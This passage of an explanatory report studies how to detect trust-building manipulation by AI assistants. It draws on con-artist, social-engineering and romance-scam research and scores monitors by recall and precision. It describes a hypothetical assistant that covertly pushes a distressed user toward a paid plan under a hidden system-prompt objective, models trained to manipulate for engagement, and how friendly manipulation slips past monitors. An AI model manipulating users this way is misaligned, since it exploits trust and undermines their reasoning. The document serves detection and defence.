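# How to detect friendly, trust-building manipulation by AI assistants before it causes harm

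## What is rapport-based manipulation, and how does it differ from kindness?

Rapport is the feeling of being understood, liked and safe with a conversation partner. Rapport-based manipulation builds that feeling, then uses it to obtain something the person would otherwise be slower to give, such as a purchase, a disclosure, a belief, an action or another hour of conversation. The manipulator draws on the trust when making the request. Con artists and romance scammers have long worked this way. AI assistants, which people now consult about money, health and loneliness, can follow the same pattern while staying courteous throughout.

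An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large quantities of text how to continue a passage plausibly. Such a program makes a poor conversation partner on its own, so developers train it further to follow instructions, keep up a persona and avoid unsafe replies (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, 2025). The training text includes fiction, dialogue and supportive exchanges, from which the model learns the wording of empathy. The operator, the business or person who deploys the assistant, then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see.

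### Two conversations in the same tone

In a hypothetical case, Daniel, who is recently divorced, opens the chat assistant in a sleep app at two in the morning. He says he has slept badly for three months and asks whether the annual subscription is worth the money. The assistant answers that three months of this would wear anyone down, and that getting to work every day through it took some strength. It then tells him that the free exercises cover what most people need, suggests getting up at the same time every day, and adds that three months of bad sleep is reason enough to see a doctor.

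In a second version, Daniel sends the same message and gets the same sympathetic opening sentence. But this time the assistant then says that he has spent a long time looking after everyone else, that it feels it knows him a little by now, and that it would choose the annual plan for a friend. The operator's system prompt tells the assistant to sell annual plans to users who mention distress. The assistant therefore has a hidden objective, a goal it pursues in the conversation without disclosing it.

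The two conversations are about equally friendly, though the second may be slightly friendlier. In the honest version, the assistant gives Daniel reasons he can check along with its sympathy, while in the other it offers sympathy in place of reasons and says nothing that bears on whether the annual plan helps anyone sleep. If Daniel could read the system prompt, the honest advice would still be persuasive, but the sales pitch would be much less so.

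Rapport alone is not a warning sign. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) lists the features of a model that build rapport: politeness, apparent shared interests, mirroring, praise, agreeableness, and remarks about the relationship itself. These features can serve honest advice or manipulation, because people more readily agree to requests from someone they like and also listen more openly to that person's good arguments. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), Anthropic's published account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses friendship to draw the line. It says the assistant should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friend does them good and not out of compulsion. It accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection.

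### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, gives the definitions most useful for measurement. It defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its aim and relies on facts, sound reasons and evidence. It succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information. Deception is a type of manipulation in which the manipulator deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion, which forcibly narrows the person's options, is a separate category.

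The sleep app would deceive Daniel if it falsely told him that the free exercises were about to disappear. It would coerce him if it threatened to publish his sleep diary unless he paid. The sales pitch can work without threats and with hardly any falsehood, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that playing on someone's emotions need not give them a false belief. The remark about knowing him a little is a harder case. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no feelings or bonds, so any display of them carries some risk of deceiving the user, even in an otherwise honest conversation.

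They also concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, because real conversations mix the two. Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence about exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

How much friendly behaviour counts as manipulation depends on whose list one uses. Akbulut and colleagues used a list of eight cues in their experiments, a cue being a feature of a message that a person or program can look for. The list includes appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency, but not flattery or warmth, so the pitch to Daniel might well score zero. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of 15 manipulation strategies, includes fostering dependence and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

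### Secrecy and intent

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, substantively revised March 2026), surveys accounts that treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. The entry opens with ten ways a man called Irving might get Tonya to do what he wants once reasons have failed. The first is to charm her into wanting to please him. Most people would recognise this as manipulative, but it need not involve tricking her, which makes it hard for the trickery account to explain.

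Much of the debate is about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that it does, and define it as influence that the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips are obvious counterexamples, because they are hard to miss. One reply is that only the intent has to be hidden. Iago, for example, wants Othello to think he is a friend. This version fits the sleep app, since Daniel notices the kindness but not its purpose. It fits much less well when a teenager nags for a phone or a chatbot makes a user feel guilty about logging off.

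Manipulation can be defined as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for example by hiding a motive or exploiting a weakness. This definition covers cases with and without secrecy. Joel Rudinow gave a similar one in 1978, which refers to "deception or by playing upon a supposed weakness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that either-or definitions like this don't explain what the two methods have in common, but that is probably acceptable for detection. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and does not require every feature of manipulation to be present in every case.

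Intent is the harder condition to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what intent would mean for one. If manipulation requires a conscious aim to lead someone astray, an assistant might never manipulate anybody, whatever it wrote. That requirement looks too strong even for humans. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim at getting one's way while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, whose extravagant presents make the relatives who neglect her feel guilty, though she never consciously intends this. The encyclopedia entry extends the problem to software that tests many versions of an interface and keeps those that hold users longest. Such software could settle on methods that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them.

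Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, get around this difficulty by using a weaker definition of intent: a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about minds or moral status, and that intent remains hard to measure. El-Sayed and colleagues instead leave intent out of their proposed definition of manipulative output. They ask whether the text is likely to change the user's beliefs or behaviour, whether it does so by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and whether it is likely to degrade the user's decision-making. Their definition is more practical for anyone who has only a transcript.

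European law also seems to cover unintended manipulation. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers manipulative techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The article also refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate. The Act also requires actual or likely significant harm, a threshold that much everyday steering would not reach.

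### Process harm and outcome harm

Manipulation can cause two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to the person's reasoning, which happens when the influence bypasses it, whatever the person then decides. Outcome harm means the person ends up worse off. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always involves process harm, while outcome harm depends on whether the attempt succeeds and whether the change runs against the person's interests. If Daniel buys the annual plan and sleeps well, or ignores the pitch and goes to bed, he has suffered only process harm. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by good arguments to feed a child a nutritious meal, with no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

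Stopping manipulation "before it causes harm" therefore means intervening while the manipulation is under way, before it leads the user to, for example, send money or reveal a secret. Strictly speaking, some harm has already occurred even at that stage.

There are other reasons to work at this stage besides timing. Outcomes depend heavily on circumstances that can't be seen in the conversation. Advice to count calories, for example, helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than about which outcomes are bad. A long conversation can influence someone in steps too small to notice, and a person with impaired judgement is more likely to choose badly. Akbulut and colleagues add that before releasing a product, a developer can reliably observe only how the model behaves, although in their experiments the frequency of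 manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds.

Shlomo Cohen, in a book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that manipulation is not typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm insecurities and smooth over awkwardness. Sarah Buss makes a related point about courtship. If they are right, a fair amount of ordinary friendliness counts as manipulation, and detecting it would not by itself justify intervening. Their argument is much weaker when an assistant hides a goal that conflicts with the user's interests. It still suggests that the decision to flag an assistant should depend on what it asks for as well as the tone leading up to the request.

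### Where the steering comes from

An assistant may steer its users because the operator told it to. Shen and colleagues sort the likely hidden incentives into five groups: making users dependent on the product, glorifying overwork, extracting personal data, influencing purchases and promoting a worldview. Each has a benign counterpart. For example, if a user writes that they have no one to talk to, an assistant meant to create dependence might present itself as the only place to turn, while a benign one might offer support that leaves the user more independent.

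A confidential system prompt is not suspicious in itself. An airline may reasonably tell its assistant not to discuss the weather, so that customers don't mistake its remarks for official word on delays. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic let operators limit or adjust what the assistant does but forbid them to turn it against users' basic interests, which rules out creating false urgency or exploiting emotions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a narrower commitment that the company will never intentionally use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. This commitment does not cover products that other firms build on its models. Both companies say their models may fall short of what these documents describe.

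Training can also teach a model to steer users, even if nobody instructs it to. Models learn from human text, some of which is manipulative, and developers often then reward them for approval, clicks or time spent. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulation can be an effective way to earn such rewards. Their example is a recommender system that draws viewers into a long video series, which they then finish because they have already spent hours on it. A model has more opportunities to manipulate when its reward depends on many steps rather than just the next one. An inspector would find nothing wrong in such an assistant's system prompt. OpenAI says in the same document that it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does them no good.

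Finally, an outsider may use a model to pose as a human friend or lover. Gressel and colleagues studied this in romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals build intimacy for weeks before steering the victim towards a fake investment. For people who use assistants, the central concerns are the operator's instructions and the model's training, but these scams supply much of the measured evidence on what a machine can achieve through rapport. That evidence needs some care when applied to assistants, because scam victims believe they are talking to a person, while assistant users usually know they are not.

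### What a monitor does, and how to score one

A monitor is a program, often a language model, that reads conversations and flags those that look harmful. Friendly manipulation is hard for it to detect because supportive talk is "benign in isolation", as Gressel and colleagues put it. Three measures describe how well a monitor performs. Recall is the share of manipulative conversations it flags. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are manipulative. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations it flags.

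Suppose that an app hosts 1,000 conversations in a day, of which 20 are manipulative, and that its monitor produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is 16 out of 20, or 80%. The false alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is 16 out of 65, or about 25%, so about three in four flagged conversations are innocent.

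The monitor's precision is low mostly because manipulation is rare. On a test set of 500 manipulative and 500 harmless conversations, the same monitor, with the same recall and false alarm rate, would flag 400 manipulative conversations and 25 harmless ones, so its precision would be 94%. High precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how the monitor would perform in an app where nearly every warm conversation is sincere.

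## How do con artists and social engineers win trust before they ask for anything?

The fullest account of how swindlers build trust is *The Big Con* (Maurer, 1940). David Maurer, a linguist, was recording the slang of American criminals and could not explain the con men's terms without explaining their swindles. His book lists ten steps that the large confidence games of the early twentieth century had in common. These games took thousands of dollars at a time from a well-to-do victim, whom the con men called the mark. The con men did not ask for serious money until the sixth step.

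### Ten steps, from choosing the victim to getting rid of him

J. Frank Norfleet, a Texas rancher, met a gang of con men in a Dallas hotel in November 1919. Amy Reading tells the story in *The Mark Inside*, which Gizmodo excerpts in *How to Spot a Sucker from 50 Paces*. To find a target, gang member Reno Hamlin had listened in on conversations at the station and in hotels, and had read the registers over the counter. He wanted a self-made man travelling alone who could raise $20,000 to $50,000 in a day or two, but was not so rich that he would refer the deal to accountants. A man far from home also could not easily ask his own banker for an opinion. So before speaking to Norfleet, the gang had selected him partly because he was away from the people most likely to correct his judgement.

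The second step is to gain the victim's confidence. Hamlin, dressed as a countryman, said he was a mule buyer and had just seen the best carload of his life in the town of Dublin. The mules were Norfleet's, and within minutes the two men had agreed on a sale. Hamlin then introduced a friend who bought land. The friend said at first that he was not free to consider Norfleet's ranch, and became keen only the next day. Reluctance like this lowers suspicion because people expect a swindler to be eager. Neither man had asked Norfleet for anything, and as far as he could tell, he was the seller.

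In the third step, an accomplice steers the victim to the "insideman", who runs the swindle. Norfleet felt something pressing into him from a hotel armchair and pulled out a wallet that the land buyer had just hidden there. He took it upstairs to its owner, a Mr Stetson, made him describe it in detail before handing it over, and refused a $100 reward. Norfleet was honest and careful, but he had only checked that the wallet was Stetson's, not whether Stetson was really a stock trader.

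Con men called the fourth step "telling the tale". Stetson apologised for being curt, said he had taken his visitors for reporters, and left them alone with papers suggesting that his employers could move share prices at will. Norfleet had to work out the opportunity from the documents himself, and people are slower to doubt a conclusion they have reached on their own.

The fifth step is the small early win, or "convincer". The con men let the victim put a modest sum into the scheme, or gave him the stake themselves, and paid him a real profit. They often let him win several times in increasing amounts, according to Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling*. Until then the victim had only a stranger's word to go on, but the profit made it seem that he had tested the scheme and found that it worked.

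Winning on a small trial stake, even several times, is no evidence that a scheme is honest, because a swindler can control the result. An honest broker with a good scheme would usually pay out on a small stake, but a swindler preparing a larger theft would make sure to. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes a modern version of this trick, in which a hustler sells a gadget that supposedly adds £50 of credit to a London travel card. The buyer checks the card in a nearby shop, which correctly reports the credit, because the hustler has swapped the card for one he had topped up earlier.

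The con men next worked out exactly how much the victim would invest and sent him home to get it. Some victims emptied their accounts, borrowed from friends or embezzled from their employers. At home the victim had time to think and people to talk to, but the con men had described the scheme as dishonest, so he had a strong reason to keep it from anyone who might have talked him out of it.

In the eighth step, the con men took the victim's money in a "big store", a fake brokerage or betting shop where every other customer was an accomplice, so everything he saw confirmed the story. Something then appeared to go wrong, and he lost it all. The ninth step was to get him out of the way before he could think about it. In an early version built on a rigged boxing match, one fighter seemed to drop dead, spurting blood, and everyone fled to avoid arrest as accessories to manslaughter. The tenth step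 was to bribe the police, which made a complaint pointless but didn't affect the victim's judgement. In the best-run games, he never learned that he had been swindled and believed he had simply lost a bet.

### Consoling the victim

If a victim protested, the gang might leave a man behind to calm him. The sociologist Erving Goffman built a theory of failure on this practice in *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952). He argues that the size of the loss does not fully explain the victim's anger. By joining the scheme, the victim has committed himself to believing he is shrewd. As he became convinced that he could not lose, he also gave up the excuses that had protected him from earlier disappointments. When the money goes, he has no defence left against the conclusion that he was an easy mark.

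The "cooler" therefore offers the victim a new way of seeing himself that he can live with. Goffman describes several methods, most of which he also finds in offices, shops and failed courtships. The cooler can let the victim rage until he is tired, or suggest that the money may not be lost after all, so that he accepts the loss gradually. He can also offer an unspoken bargain in which the victim leaves without fuss and nobody hears what happened. Goffman adds that the cooler must befriend the victim beforehand to have an acceptable reason to stay around. Rapport is therefore also useful after the request, to keep the victim from telling anyone.

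In a currency scam that Stajano and Wilson describe, the friend who consoles the two tourists is a hustler posing as a fellow victim. He appears to have lost as much as they did, which makes them feel less foolish, and he warns them that a criminal gang might retaliate if they go to the police. The hustlers also keep the sum too small to be worth a fight.

This silence limits what anyone can know about con men. Maurer's evidence is mostly testimony from working criminals, who had reason to make their trade sound clever. He changed names, attributed some episodes to the wrong people and altered circumstances, though he maintained that the principles remained intact. Con men and police officials told him that about 90% of victims never complained, but neither group could easily count people who kept quiet. *A victim turns the tables on con men*, a Christian Science Monitor interview with Reading,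 discusses Norfleet, who was unusual in telling the world what had happened and then hunting the gang down. Goffman doesn't provide independent evidence, since he took most of his underworld terms from Maurer. The record favours swindles that somebody enjoyed describing or exposed. Failed approaches hardly appear in it, so nobody can say how often the ten steps worked.

Maurer's explanation of why the cons worked is also open to doubt. He held that a con man prospers only because his victim is dishonest, and quoted the maxim "You can't cheat an honest man". Norfleet had banned gambling on the ranch he managed and turned down a reward for returning a wallet, but the gang still took $45,000 from him.

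### Obedience and kindness

Frank Stajano, a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson, a writer and performer on the BBC series *The Real Hustle*, drew on a wider range of victims. Wilson's team re-enacted several hundred scams on unsuspecting members of the public, then returned their money. Stajano and Wilson extracted seven principles from these scams. Maurer would have recognized four: people overlook risks while their attention is on something they want, feel safe when others seem to be taking the same risk, are easy to steer once a hustler knows what they need, and keep quiet if they have done something wrong themselves. A fifth is that people under time pressure make quicker and less reasoned decisions. The remaining two, social compliance and kindness, do not depend on the victim's greed.

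Social compliance is the habit of obeying people in authority. A stranger can rarely make someone do something unusual, but can easily exploit this habit by posing as a policeman or a manager. In one re-enactment, Wilson posed as a police officer, told a man who had come to buy a car to stay in his chair or face arrest, and then drove off in the car. The man sat there for more than 20 minutes. In other scams, a fluorescent jacket was enough to get the keys to an expensive car, and a jeweller thanked fake officers as they took away her necklace, supposedly as evidence.

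A con artist can convey authority without being stern. Stajano and Wilson retell the former hacker Kevin Mitnick's account of persuading a state police clerk to look up confidential records by showing that he knew the right jargon, procedures and telephone numbers. Each correct detail made him sound more like a colleague. Stajano and Wilson accept Mitnick's view that police and soldiers are especially vulnerable to this because their training teaches them not to question rank. They therefore advise organisations that expect staff to check strangers' identities to give them permission to be awkward about it.

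The kindness principle joined the list in the 2011 revision. Stajano and Wilson (2015) write on a poster that people are fundamentally nice and willing to help, and that hustlers take advantage of this. It replaced the Deception principle, which by their own account applied to practically every scam and so did little to distinguish them. Several of the earlier cases fit the new principle, including Norfleet's return of a wallet. In another, a woman in a café holds up her watch to show the time to someone tapping at the window, while an accomplice takes her bag from under the chair. In a third, a shop assistant accepts a parcel for an absent boss and pays the £60 charge out of the till.

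The programme's standard advice is that an offer that sounds too good to be true probably is. That would not have helped these victims, who expected to gain nothing. The request was small and ordinary, and refusing it would have felt rude. Kindness is the hardest of the seven to guard against because the only complete defence is to stop helping strangers.

Television is a poor source of success rates because producers can cut the failures. When the team set up a fake recruitment agency to collect personal details, one applicant, who worked with the police to help fraud victims, refused to give any that could compromise her. The producer cut her from the programme over Wilson's protests. *Quantifying Persuasion* (Lawall, 2025) provides some numerical support, based on 300 samples of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or access. Liking and authority were the best predictors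 of whether an attack succeeded, while scarcity was the most common tactic but did not significantly predict success.

### The social engineering cycle

Security professionals use the term "social engineering" for getting access or information by manipulating people instead of breaking into machines. Mitnick's book *The Art of Deception* (2002) divides it into four phases: research, developing rapport and trust, exploiting the trust, and using the information obtained. Many later versions end with the attacker leaving without a trace. The first phase corresponds to Maurer's choice of victim, and the second to the long stretch from the mule deal to the small early win.

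Francois Mouton's thesis, *Social Engineering Attack Detection Model*, expands the cycle to address its shortcomings. In Mouton's version, the attacker first chooses a goal and a target, and there is an added preparation phase between gathering information and making contact. In the last phase, debriefing, the attacker returns the target to a normal emotional state and then decides whether to stop or seek more from them. Part of this phase is what Goffman called cooling out. A target who feels that nothing odd has happened has no reason to report the attack, and the attacker can approach them again.

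*Cyber Social Engineering Kill Chain* criticises Mitnick's cycle as too general to guide any particular defence. The criticism seems fair, especially for the second phase, developing rapport and trust, because a conscientious volunteer does that too.

### A backdoor built on two years of help

XZ Utils is a set of free data-compression tools that most Linux systems include. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him improvements. The table is based on *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the programmer Russ Cox compiled from the public record.

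| Date | Jia Tan | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Sends a first, harmless patch | |
| April 2022 | Sends another harmless patch | "Jigar Kumar" complains that patches wait for years |
| May 2022 | Helps Collin privately | "Dennis Ens" asks whether anyone still maintains the Java version |
| June 2022 | Continues to contribute | Kumar says nothing will progress without a new maintainer; Ens urges Collin to hand over |
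| December 2022 | Adds changes to the project directly | |
| March 2023 | Publishes a first release | |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Hides a backdoor in test files and releases version 5.6.0 | |
| March 2024 | Releases version 5.6.1 | "Hans Jansen" asks the Debian project to adopt it |

Collin replied to the complaints on 8 June 2022. He wrote that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, that XZ was an unpaid hobby project, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Ens answered that he was sorry about the mental health problems but that Collin should be aware of his own limits. By 29 June, Collin was calling Jia Tan practically a co-maintainer.

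Jia Tan did not have to press for control in public. The other accounts made an overworked maintainer appear to be letting his users down, and Jia Tan was the obvious solution. Investigators widely suspect that the same people ran all of these accounts, though nobody has publicly established who they were. If so, they divided the work much as Maurer's gangs did, and the victim had no reason to connect the people who were unpleasant to him with his friend. Jia Tan's early patches did what they claimed to do, so they served the same purpose as the small win in a con.

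The backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it because his logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, before most major systems had adopted the new version. Nobody had seen enough cause for alarm in two years of correspondence. A backdoor that slowed logins less might have survived much longer, and similar attempts that were never detected would be missing from the record.

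### Favours and small requests

Unlike case histories, experiments can compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Reciprocity, the felt obligation to return a favour, even an unrequested one, is one of the two most studied mechanisms. In Dennis Regan's *Effects of a Favor and Liking on Compliance* (1971), about 80 male students each took part in a session alongside another student who was secretly working for Regan. This accomplice brought some participants a Coke after a break, and later asked all the participants to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the drink bought about twice as many as those who had not.

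Regan also varied how likeable the accomplice was by letting participants overhear him being pleasant or rude on the telephone. People who liked him more bought more tickets when he had done them no favour, but liking made little difference when he had. Obligation and rapport are therefore separate ways to gain compliance, and a manipulator who does someone a favour can rely less on charm.

The strength of the obligation varies widely outside the laboratory. For Armin Falk's *Gift Exchange in the Field* (2007), a charity posted about 10,000 appeals in Switzerland. Enclosing a small gift raised the number of donations by 17%, and a larger gift raised it by 75%. *It's Not the Thought that Counts* (2018), by Catherine Eckel, David Herberich and Jonathan Meer, found that sending luggage tags to a US university's alumni did not increase giving. Phillip Kunz and Michael Woolcott reported in 1976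 that about 20% of strangers who received a Christmas card from them sent one back. When Brian Meier tried something similar with 755 people forty years later, 2% did. People may have become warier of unexpected kindness from strangers, or they may just send fewer cards.

A concession can also work as a favour. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, were refused, and then asked for only the zoo trip, 50% agreed. Oliver Genschow and colleagues repeated the experiment in Germany and reported in 2021 that the effect held.

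The second mechanism works in the opposite order, with a small request followed by a large one. In *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966), Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser telephoned housewives in Palo Alto, California, and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards to list household products. Of those who received only this request, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered eight questions about soap three days earlier. In a second experiment, residents first agreed to display a small sign about safe driving. Two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn, and 76% agreed, while only 17% of people who hadn't received the first request did.

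Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who agree to something small start to see themselves as the sort of person who helps, much as Goffman's victim comes to think of himself as shrewd. Later work has found that the effect is real but far smaller than these figures imply. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues pooled the first fifteen years of studies and found a weak average effect. Nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite effect.

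Jerry Burger's 1999 review helps explain the inconsistency. The effect is stronger when people carry out the first request rather than just agree to it, and when the second request continues the first. It weakens, and can reverse, when the same person makes the larger request straight away, probably because people feel they have done their share. The experiments involved soap surveys and lawn signs, so they are weak evidence about how people are persuaded to hand over their life savings. But the Dallas gang did avoid having the same man make the larger requests. Hamlin, who had befriended Norfleet over the mules, dropped out after the second day and left those requests to others.

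## How does a romance scam move from first contact to loss?

An online romance scam, like older confidence games, builds trust before taking money, but the scammer and victim may never meet, and they communicate mostly in writing. Monica Whitty's *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* (2013) remains the standard account of how the scam unfolds. Whitty, a psychologist then at the University of Leicester, interviewed 20 victims, usually for three to five hours each. Sixteen had lost between £300 and £240,000. The other four had lost no money but had believed in the relationship and considered themselves victims. These four accounts help show where the scam can fail.

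### Whitty's seven stages

Stage 1 of the model, before the criminal appears, is the victim's hope of finding an ideal partner, which all 20 victims shared. In stage 2, the victim comes across a profile that uses stolen photographs and seems to match that ideal. For women, the profile was typically of a successful businessman or a senior army officer, often widowed with a child. For heterosexual men, it was typically of a much younger woman who was studying or in low-paid work.

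Stage 3 is grooming, a term Whitty takes from research on child sexual abuse, where it means befriending a child to win trust before the abuse begins. According to Whitty's *Anatomy of the Online Dating Romance Scam* (2015), the criminal declared love within a week or two of first contact and asked to move from the dating site to email and instant messaging. Morning messages and long evening chats then became part of the victim's day. Victims confided things they had told nobody else, and many found this therapeutic. They noticed only afterwards that they had revealed far more than the other person had.

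Whitty explains the closeness with Joseph Walther's theory of "hyperpersonal" relationships. In written conversation, the sender chooses what to show and the receiver imagines the rest favorably, so two people can come to feel closer than they would face to face. Most online daters end this effect by meeting within weeks, but the scammer claims to be abroad, which gives both of them a reason to keep writing. Victims also reread old messages, so one affectionate email could affect them many times.

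For most of this stage the criminal asks for nothing. Towards the end, they may ask for a small present, such as perfume or a mobile phone, to test whether the victim is ready.

Stage 4 is the "sting", the first serious request for money. Criminals usually ask for small sums first and then larger ones, but some start with a crisis. A woman whom Whitty calls Fiona had been in contact with a man for about a month. When he asked, she had told him that she wanted to live in France and how much money she had. He had requested nothing from her until he sent a message begging for help, and she lost more than £90,000 over a weekend.

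A refusal may not end the scam, because the criminal can go back to grooming and try again later. Some people do escape at this point. One man, Mark, began asking questions when the story became too much for him, and he broke off contact after the scammer accused him of not caring.

In stage 5 the requests continue, either as one crisis after another or as small sums over several years. If the victim refuses, the criminal may ask for less, a concession like the one in Cialdini's zoo experiment. Few victims reached stage 6, in which the criminal pressed people who had no money left into sexual acts in front of a webcam. In stage 7, re-victimisation, the criminal returns posing as a police officer who can recover the money for a fee, or confesses to the fraud and claims to have fallen in love with the victim during it. One male victim had fallen for such scams more than 40 times.

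### Why people kept paying

Criminals told several of the women a story about a soldier's luggage that shows how the requests grow. The soldier is about to retire to Britain and asks the woman to look after some bags. A "diplomat" then calls to say the seals on the bags are expiring and renewing them costs £1,000 or more, payable within hours. She pays, but is told the money arrived too late. Customs officers have supposedly X-rayed the bags and found gold and cash, which will be lost unless she pays about £20,000. Each new request follows from the supposed failure of the last payment, so she never has to decide from scratch whether to get involved.

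Whitty compares such episodes to the near-win in gambling, where three lemons and an orange on a slot machine keep a player gambling. In many of her cases the near-win was a planned meeting that fell through. The victim paid for a flight, told friends and family, and then heard of an accident on the way to the airport. One woman, Pam, dressed up and took a £50 taxi to meet a plane, but the scammer was not on it. The con men in Dallas had to pay out real profits to make their scheme convincing, but a near-win costs the scammer nothing and still suggests to the victim that the prize exists. Whitty did not test this interpretation, though. She also found that victims were reluctant to write off money they had already spent, which would produce much the same behaviour.

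Victims noticed things that were wrong. Whitty's interviewees often checked facts and asked for documents, and the criminals sent forged ones. This contradicts some earlier writers' argument that strong emotion stops people from examining the details of a scam. One woman thought it odd that an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam on a Nigerian airline, and it reminded her of Nigerian email frauds. When she asked, the criminal added a Nigerian ambassador to the story, and she accepted the explanation. Whitty attributes this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people can relieve by explaining one away.

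Most of the victims had been warned by a friend or relative that they were being duped, and had dismissed the warning. Occasionally the friend was convinced first. Ann's sceptical friend decided that the man must be genuine after an enormous box of flowers arrived, and Ann then started sending money.

Knowing about romance scams did not reliably protect people. One man left a scammer after two weeks, when she or he asked for money, supposedly from a business trip to Nigeria. He was also writing to someone in "Romania" who had waited more than a year to ask for money, and he believed that relationship was real. This is only one case, but it suggests that a patient scammer can deceive someone who would recognize a hasty one.

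### From five stages to seven, and what the model leaves out

Whitty's earlier account has five stages: the profile, grooming, the sting, sexual abuse and revelation. It is based on the same 20 interviews, along with 200 posts from a victims' support site and an interview with an officer of the UK's Serious Organised Crime Agency. The later model adds the victim's initial hopes and separates the first request from those that follow. It also replaces revelation with re-victimisation, because victims often stayed involved after learning the truth, usually from the police.

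The stages in both versions describe a common order, but victims skip stages or return to earlier ones. The five-stage paper alone describes four routes through the sting. A monitor that waited for each stage in turn would miss many real cases.

*What do we know about online romance fraud studies?* (Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues, 2023) reviews 26 empirical studies published up to 2021. Whitty wrote or co-wrote nine of them, and her framework was dominant. The reviewers criticise it for focusing on individual victims' psychology and neglecting the social conditions that support fraud. They also argue that it overlooks earlier work by West African scholars on advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays modest sums in the hope of a much larger one.

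Their objection that the model relies on victims' accounts matters most for detection. Victims see only their own conversation, recall it knowing how it ended, and don't know which other targets the criminal tried and gave up on. The sample also had no comparison group of people whose online romance was genuine. Many genuine couples probably go through the first three stages too, at least up to the request for a present.

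### The version that ends in an investment

The scammers' own training material fills part of this gap. Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, analysed 26 manuals from channels on the messaging service Telegram, ranging from three pages to more than 200. The manuals cover romance-baiting, in which the fake investment is usually in cryptocurrency. In them, the scammers call victims "clients" and use terms taken from livestock farming, "hunting", "raising" and "killing", for the stages of the scam.

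Raising, the trust-building stage, is the longest. The manuals tell scammers to share things about themselves gradually, ask about the victim's day, remember birthdays and talk about a future together. If the victim doesn't want romance, the scammer can offer friendship or take an interest in the victim's children.

The criminals in Whitty's interviews mostly posed as people in trouble who needed rescuing, whereas the investment scammer appears rich and generous and offers to teach the victim a skill. Asyalı and colleagues found instructions telling scammers to remind victims that the decision was theirs, and to stage small wins, with an occasional loss, so that victims felt increasingly capable. Such a conversation may contain no plea for help, and someone looking for pressure could even find the remarks about free choice reassuring.

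Manuals show what scammers are supposed to do, but scammers may not follow them, and the tactics may not work. These manuals are undated and mostly concern Chinese victims, and the analysis relied on machine translation, with a native speaker checking the key passages. Asyalı and colleagues link the tactics to seven psychological and communication theories, including attachment theory. But they chose those seven from a list of 38 based on how well they fitted the tactics, so the fit is weak evidence that the theories explain why people pay.

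The manuals resembled each other in structure and themes, but no two shared passages word for word. Lazarus and colleagues likewise report that romance fraudsters adapt their scripts to each target, which makes the scam hard for monitors to catch with filters that look for a standard storyline.

### Who does the work

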